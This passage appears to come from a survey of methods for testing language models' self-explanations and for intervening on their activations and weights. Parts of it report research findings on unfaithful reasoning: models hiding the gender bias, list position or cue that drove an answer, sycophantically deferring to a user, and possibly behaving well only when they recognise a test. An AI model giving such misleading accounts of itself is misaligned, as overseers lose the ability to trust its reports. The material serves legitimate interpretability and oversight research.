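Here $z$ is the original entry, $z'$ is the model's suggestion, and $z_M$ is the nearest entry that reverses the decision. The distance $d$ is the average change across all features, with each change divided by that feature's range, so it runs from 0 to 1.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When o3 was asked for the smallest edit that would work, only about 40% of its suggestions were valid, though those were very close to the nearest entry. Across the seven models, the share of valid suggestions on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact nearest entry in more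 than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Oversized edits do change the prediction, but the clinician learns almost nothing from them. Undersized edits are worse, because a patient might work to reach a blood pressure that would not have changed the prediction.

A likely cause of the failures is that the models never tried to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts, DeepSeek-R1 70B described the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system. Telling it to predict itself raised the valid share only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Unstable decisions do not explain the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. o3 also had no trouble with the distance measure, picking the closest of four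 entries every time. All of these models have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether an explanation predicts other answers

Most explanations that models give are reasons rather than edited inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these explanations by counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. This measures how well a reader can predict the model's answers to related questions from its explanation. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

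GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. It also answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

Chen and colleagues measured the "precision" of an explanation as the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

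Here $C^*$ is the set of related questions that the explanation seems to settle, $h(x')$ is the reader's prediction of the model's answer to question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. A second measure, "generality", is how varied those questions are, since an explanation that settles only near-copies of the original question is of little use. Precision was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more accurate.

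The 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted almost as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict each answer both without and with the explanation, and computed the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

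NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, it is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and the two people in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, which is a gain of 4 to 11 percentage points in raw accuracy. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. They also describe as positive the results of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested human readers as well as language models.

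All five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit for behaviour that arose in real conversations. They sampled 30 responses to each of many user prompts, and a language model picked out unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then tested 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

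The researchers then asked two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour of this kind. They gave five other models these explanations along with the original conversations, and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The five models did no better than when they had only the conversations.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from those of the positive study because the tasks differ, which seems right. A description of a patient has a handful of named features, so an explanation helps even if it only indicates which ones affected the decision. In a long conversation, the cause could be almost anything, including the name of a parameter. The positive result is relevant to routine decisions about structured cases, while the negative one matters more for finding out why a model did something strange.

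### Stated reasons and measured effects

Another way to check an explanation is to change the factors in a question one by one and compare their effects with the reasons the model gives. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. With only the genders swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time.

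They compare two quantities for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The causal effect is the average divergence between the model's answers with and without a change to the concept:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big[\,P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\;\|\;P(Y \mid x)\,\big]$$

$Y$ is the answer and $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept. If the swap is the only alternative, the effect of gender in the nurse example is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The other quantity is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, which is zero for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across all its concepts.

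Such a correlation is unreliable when a question contains only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model to pool information across questions. They also report which concepts the explanations left out, because a decent score could conceal a single important omission. On questions about social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the influence of safety measures, and some left out the influence of social bias. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. As with the concept edits in the previous section, the results depend on another language model, which lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and judges what each explanation implies.

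A mismatch can have causes other than hidden bias. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations of income predictions were associated with changes to education and occupation, but not to race, sex or age. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

A model's written reasoning can also give the wrong cause for its choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in its reasoning it attributed this to the show being a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. The show's fame may have contributed to the choice, but its position on the list mattered more.

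In other cases the reasoning omits the cause. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the same model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 runs. Of the 30 reasoning texts, 27 contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote the peace-seeking version in only 3 of 30 runs.

### Training models to explain themselves better

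An explanation can be tested by whether it helps predict a model's answers, and this test can also serve as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what its answer would be without the cue. Training favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When the reasoning is misleading, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, then trains on the new version.

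The training is meant to make the model report when it defers to the user, not to stop it from deferring. In one case, a user asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong and suggested that it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion but justified the answer only on the grounds that the offence was mild. After training, it still agreed, but its reasoning called the act inconsiderate and then stated that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

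On one dataset, the share of influenced answers that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Other tests showed how narrow the improvement was:

- When the counterfactuals were related questions instead of planted cues, accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from more consistent answers and not from better reasoning.
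- For cues that argue against an answer, the detection score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour one.
- Training on cues did not carry over to the related questions, or the other way round.

Karvonen and colleagues got broader results by training models on the effects of their prompt edits. They showed a model its own conversation and a proposed edit, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behaviour. With about 37,000 to 40,000 examples, two Qwen models improved substantially on new investigations, on conversations from a different source and on planted hints. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversations. But when the researchers trained the models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they contained specific counterfactuals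 that were often wrong. Judging someone else's edit seems much easier than proposing the right one.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a similar reward, and gives "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" as an example of an explanation the reward might favour. Although the policy would be poor, the explanation, if accurate, would be excellent because it would let an auditor predict when the model refuses too much or too little.

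### Does an explanation have to come from the mechanism?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that models' statements about their own outputs are not really explanations, because a model asked to explain an output simply runs again and predicts more text. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they are supposed to describe.

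Sarkar holds that chatbots cannot explain their own behaviour, but he worries that people will trust their explanations anyway. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that they were real. Sarkar would have chatbots state that they cannot explain themselves and then offer arguments for and against the answer, which could still help people think critically.

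His premise about access seems too strong. While a model writes an explanation, attention can carry forward values the model computed at earlier positions in the conversation, including some that helped produce the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses these values to report on itself.

The main reply to Sarkar is that an explanation which improves prediction carries information about the model, however the explanation was produced. A link to the mechanism also doesn't make an explanation useful by itself. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, but no human could predict anything from reading them.

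Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models have knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 36% with its own explanations and 32% with the replacements. This suggests that the models have some self-knowledge, but that an outsider's explanations can provide most of the predictive value. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about their own and each other's behaviour. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did, though earlier studies with planted hints gave conflicting results on this point.

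*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also questions whether these explanations come from introspection, and objects that the tests rely on a single run, which is weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. This variation explains part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most frequent answer would have achieved an NSG of 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%. More than half of the shortfall must therefore have some other cause.

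When investigators can make an edit and rerun the model, the model's own explanation is useful mainly for suggesting which edits to try. It would be much more useful where no edit can change only the factor in question, for example when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for these harder cases.

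## Experiments that alter a model's internal activations

Anyone with a model's weights can pause its computation, change some activations and then resume it. Ablation removes part of the activations, activation patching replaces part of them with values from another run, and steering adds something to them.

### Removing a component or a piece of information

In an ablation, a researcher switches off a neuron or an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer) by replacing its activation, then measures how the output changes. Zero may be a very unusual value for that component, so researchers often use the component's average over ordinary text instead. The average can also be unusual. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose values, plotted against each other, always fall on a circle. Their average is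 the centre of the circle, a combination that no input produces.

Millière and Buckner point out a more basic difficulty. Networks spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts, so switching off one neuron may weaken many concepts slightly without removing any. A method called iterative nullspace projection removes a piece of information instead of a component. Researchers train a probe for some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe reads the property along a direction $w$ of length 1, they subtract that part of each activation $h$:

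$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

After researchers remove the direction a probe uses to detect a property in a model's activations, a new probe may detect it along another direction, so they repeat the removal until probes of that type fail. If the model then gets worse at a task, it was probably using the property.

In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's activations to test whether it uses clause boundaries to predict verb agreement. In a sentence such as "The keys that the boy carries are heavy", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not with "boy", which is in the relative clause "that the boy carries". The researchers hid the verb and changed the activation at that position to mark the verb either as inside the clause, which is wrong, or more firmly as outside it. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the first change should cause more agreement errors and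 the second fewer. BERT's predictions shifted in the expected directions. This is better evidence than an ordinary ablation gives, because simply damaging the activation would probably have increased the errors in both cases.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching works like this:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
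2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the France prompt. Everything after that point runs as usual.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carried something that the model uses to choose the capital. To measure how far it moves, one can take the difference between the two logits, $D = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Berlin}}$, and compute the share of the original answer that the patch recovers:

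$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Germany}}}{D_{\text{France}} - D_{\text{Germany}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference $D$ ("Paris" minus "Berlin") is 6 on the France prompt and −4 on the Germany prompt, and that patching one component raises it from −4 to 4. The patch recovers 8/10, or 80%, of the difference between the prompts, and the model now answers "Paris". Patching another component might raise $D$ only to −1, which recovers 30%. "Berlin" would still be the more likely answer, so an experimenter who looked only at the top answer would record no effect. The share recovered also depends on the scale. If we consider only these two answers and measure the change in the probability of "Paris" instead of the logits, the first patch recovers 98%.

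The method adapts causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. In their terms, changing the country in the prompt has a total effect of 10 on $D$. The 8 points that the patch restores are the component's indirect effect, the part of the total effect that can pass through that component alone. Causal tracing, a variant that first damages the input with noise, is best known for its use in attempts to find where models store facts.

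The location of a patch also matters. Replacing everything at the position of "Germany" before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the prompt, and replacing everything at the last position after the final layer copies the answer. Both recover 100% but reveal nothing about how the model computes the answer, so the informative patches are the ones between these two points.

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of swap on 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using 8,800 facts about capitals, authors and other subjects. They replaced the whole state at the last token of the subject's name, at the layer that had worked best on a separate set of facts. When both states came from the same model, the output changed to the new subject's answer in a median of 55% of swaps. The models could recall all the facts involved, so missing knowledge can't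 explain the failures. The textbook example shows a real effect, but the same swap often fails on other facts.

They also copied states between different models, after rotating and rescaling activations to align the two models. This worked in a median of 41% of swaps, while controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. In another test, a state from another model made the recipient answer correctly for 18% of the facts it had stored but failed to recall. A wrong answer can evidently come from a poor internal state for the subject, even when the weights contain the fact. It would be hard to distinguish this from a fact missing from the weights using prompt experiments alone.

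### Adding a direction

Steering doesn't require a matching run. The researcher chooses a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and adds their product to the activations at one or more layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

One common way to get the vector is to average the activations over texts that have some quality, such as politeness, and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Another is to search for a vector that produces the desired outputs, using the same kind of gradual optimisation that trains the model.

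Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) derives a vector for every token in the vocabulary at each layer. The vector is the direction that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model most disposed to produce that token, either immediately or later. Researchers can use this tool, called the Jacobian lens, to read an activation by listing the words it points towards, or to change the activation.

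In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. While the model was processing this message, they added the vector for a word such as "lightning". The model named the planted word in most trials, but the vector did not make it mention the word earlier in its reply. A vector's effect can thus depend on what the model is doing when the effect occurs.

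### Changing one step of a computation

Interventions are more informative when a hypothesis about a model's intermediate steps predicts a particular new answer. *Emergent World Representations* (2023) gave an early demonstration with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board or told the rules, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. Because this information might have been only a by-product of the moves, the researchers altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions then largely matched the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised sequences of moves.

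Real language models have no known structure, such as a game board, for researchers to look for. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, first builds a "replacement model" by swapping the MLP layers for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component uses features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label. The method then draws an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another in producing one particular output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers need to check it by intervening on the original.

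Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this replacement would not have produced California's capital.

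The reported successes are selected cases, since only about 25% of prompts gave the researchers a satisfying insight, according to the summary in *Circuit Tracing*, a page of research notes from Knowledge Atlas. The graphs also didn't explain why attention moved information from one position rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this.

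Using the Jacobian lens, researchers could count how often such a swap works. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To swap in "ant", the researchers measured how far the activation pointed along each word's direction, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude then answered "6". Over 50 prompts of this kind, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

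The "spider" direction may already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly rather than through an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

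They also tested whether one swap could change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model named. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common where the lens had found little of the original concept. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, but we can't tell which from the failures alone.

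In another set of tests, the researchers examined when the model uses a concept that is present in its activations. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in the activations during both tasks, but that representation was a cause of only the first answer. The researchers used eight passages, though the swap changed the author named in essentially every trial.

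*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, calls the evidence compelling but predicts that the lens will have limited practical use, such as suggesting explanations of strange behaviour for investigators to test. That seems fair, since swaps made with the lens fail in a third to a half of cases even on simple factual questions.

### Causes that conceal one another

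When a swap changes an answer as predicted, something about that component matters. A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break if we removed either throw, so when we test them one at a time, neither seems to have mattered.

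Two attention heads can be related in the same way, just as two words in a headline could each be enough to slant a story. What an experiment finds depends on whether it removes a signal or adds one:

| How the heads work together | Both are active, and one is switched off | Neither is active, and one is switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | The behaviour appears |
| Both are necessary | The behaviour disappears | No change |

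Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, since a component may show an effect in only one of them. In the capitals example, this means copying activations from the France run into the Germany run and vice versa.

Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that serve as backups, doing little until the main head stops working. Ablating the main head then understates its normal contribution, because the backup partly makes up for the loss. Testing the backup alone suggests that it has no role, because its effect appears only after the main head is switched off.

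Joint ablation, which switches off several components at once, can reveal effects that ablating one component at a time misses. But a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the most influential component found so far and looks for the next one to add. This works well for backups but less well when two components are equally active and neither has an effect alone, because the search has no basis for choosing the first component.

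It is unclear how common that last case is. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed example in a large language model, and expected that the effects of several components would usually add up, so that each would be detectable. More recent work is broadly consistent with this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The neurons may each contribute a little, or they may be redundant, but in both cases testing one neuron at a time would poorly explain how the model recalls the fact.

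Joint ablation can also show how much a model can do without. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. The increase should have been much larger if the weak activations were important in combination, which no single-neuron test would have revealed.

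An ablation can have little average effect on ordinary text and still cause a serious loss on particular tasks, so a component's importance has to be stated relative to a task. In one of the Jacobian lens experiments, researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Most predictions in ordinary text changed little, but on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the most extensive version of the ablation reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

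Even when experiments correctly show that A affects B and B affects C, changing A may not change C. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one neuron may control a second, and the second may control the answer, but changing the first may leave the answer the same because it also causes a compensating change.

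A search for a circuit, meaning a set of connected components that performs some task, will leave gaps if it keeps only components that affect the final answer. For example, one published circuit from the tiny model Pythia 70M was meant to explain how the model continues a numbered list. It contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target and found a path from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The new map also included features for citation brackets, probably because of a quirk in the sampled texts. Keeping every local cause would soon make a map too large to understand, so researchers have to judge what to leave out.

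### States the model never produces

A patched or steered activation may be one that the model would never compute on any real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric argument. Suppose that a model's natural states for some class of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Two of these states are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, both on the edge. Now copy the first coordinate of the first state into the second. The result is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

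$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The patched state lies outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its normal range. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues found that three popular methods move activations away from their natural distribution in practice. One adds the average difference between two classes. Another rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features. The third learns which directions to swap so that they match the variables of a simpler algorithm. Some interventions are also large. Grant and colleagues note that experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15.

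An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features do not affect the later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the output unchanged, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. The change is a problem if it activates a part of the network that plays no role on natural inputs and happens to produce the expected answer.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this occurs. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. One of these units computes

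$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural states for class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those for class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The unit gives zero for all four, so it never affects a natural decision. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, for which the unit gives 0.5 while the other two units give zero. The network now answers A, as a researcher looking for the "A direction" would hope, but through a unit that no natural A input activates.

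One can check for this by moving the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states. The unit then becomes inactive, and the network no longer outputs A. This check is imperfect because the network never produces the point between the two natural states either. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant side effects. When the network receives one more input from the surrounding context, the same altered state still produces A in most contexts, but it produces a third answer, C, in a range of contexts where no natural state would. A test that used only contexts where the altered state produces A would miss this.

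Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. Suppose a swap should produce a state that represents "France" and "capital". The researchers average natural states that represent both, and call the result $h_{CL}$, for "counterfactual latent". During training they penalise the altered state $\hat{h}$ for differing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{CL} \rVert}$$

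The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. This penalty is added, with an adjustable weight, to the usual objective of producing the predicted answer.

In a model with seven billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced the measured distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps remained more than 99% accurate. In this task, directions learned with the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of training, and a larger distance during training predicted worse transfer.

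Even so, a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. The penalty treats harmless and harmful differences alike, and its benefit for transfer has been shown only on simple artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the activations and repeat it in different contexts, which would take little effort compared with most of the work described here. How much a hidden pathway matters also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to make a model more polite can accept a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but that pathway would undermine a claim to have found how the model normally produces polite text.

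### One direction, several names

Researchers often take successful steering as evidence that a direction in the activations represents a concept. For example, if adding a vector makes the output more negative in tone, they may label the vector "negative sentiment". This interpretation draws on the linear representation hypothesis. In one version of the hypothesis, a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

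*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both parts of that hypothesis. Hewitt used optimisation to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, such that adding $\alpha_i v$ steered the model towards task $i$ and not towards the other three tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

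A vector's effect can change with its strength because later layers respond nonlinearly to activations. Moving the activations further in the same direction can take them into regions that those layers process quite differently. The name "the negative sentiment direction" would be right for Hewitt's vector at one strength and wrong at three others, and an experiment that tried only the first strength would not reveal this. A more defensible claim would specify the vector, its strength, the layer and the kinds of prompt on which it had the effect.

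Hewitt sees no reason to consider vectors from averages or sparse autoencoders more natural than the vectors with strange properties that he searched for, though one might argue that only the former correspond to something the model actually uses. He argues that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by optimisation often steer better. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He allows that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

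His result proves that misleading vectors exist, but not that they are common among those researchers normally use. Other work raises some concern about those too. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested vectors for 950 concepts, made by four steering methods, in the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector encodes its concept, a sparse autoencoder's breakdown of it should include the matching feature, but that feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder's features may partly explain this, since a concept may have no single matching feature. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from a related puzzle, that a vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. We would not expect this if a single direction had one fixed meaning.

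A common safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same size. If that changes the output just as much, the original result came from disturbing the model and not from anything special about the vector. The comparison is necessary but easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly everything the model uses. Many vectors would therefore outperform it even if they didn't represent the concepts they are named after. Hewitt's vector could pass such a test at all four strengths.

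A stricter control compares a vector with plausible alternatives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits each concept's vector into the part that the Jacobian lens captures and the remainder, and gives both parts the same size. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and used each part to try to change which item it named. The first part, with only 6–7% of the vector's variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Both parts came from the same concept, so a general disturbance can't explain the difference. The result supports a claim only about which part of the vector affects the model's reports, and a different task might depend on the other part.

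## Experiments that edit stored facts in a model's weights

Patching an activation changes only a single run. The weights stay the same, so the next time the model is given "The capital of France is", it outputs "Paris" again. To learn which lasting features of a model produce an answer, researchers have to change the weights. Facts are a convenient test because a good edit should change the model's answers about one subject and leave its other answers unchanged.

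The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They first looked for the place where the model retrieves a fact, then tried to overwrite the fact there. Researchers still disagree about what such an edit proves.

### Tracing a fact through the network

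To find the place, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store all its activations.
2. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
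3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the state at one position and layer with its clean value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ be the probabilities of "Seattle" in the clean run, the damaged run and the run that restores state $h$. The total effect is what the noise takes away, and the indirect effect is what the single state brings back:

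$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state could undo much of this drop at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the answer is nearly complete there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The average effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

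The researchers then tried to separate the effects of the MLP and attention parts of each layer. Restoring the output of one MLP layer or one attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. In another test, they restored a state but held the later MLP layers at that position to their damaged values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention layers fixed produced no such pattern. The MLP layers between the lowest and higher layers therefore seem essential to how the model processes the subject.

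These results are averages, and individual facts could differ considerably from them. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word. The results also depend on the strength of the noise, which was three times the normal spread of token vectors. With much weaker noise, the model kept too much of the answer for the effects to show. Other kinds of strong noise gave similar results. However, a noisy vector corresponds to no real word, so the earlier worry about unnatural states applies here too.

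Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the traces, that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

If this account is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one MLP layer. Such a layer first turns the vector at each position into a list of activations, called the key, and then multiplies the key by a matrix $W$. The layer adds the result, called the value, to the residual stream. These keys and values are different from the keys and values in attention. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps many stored keys to their values, and changes $W$ so that it maps one key to a new value.

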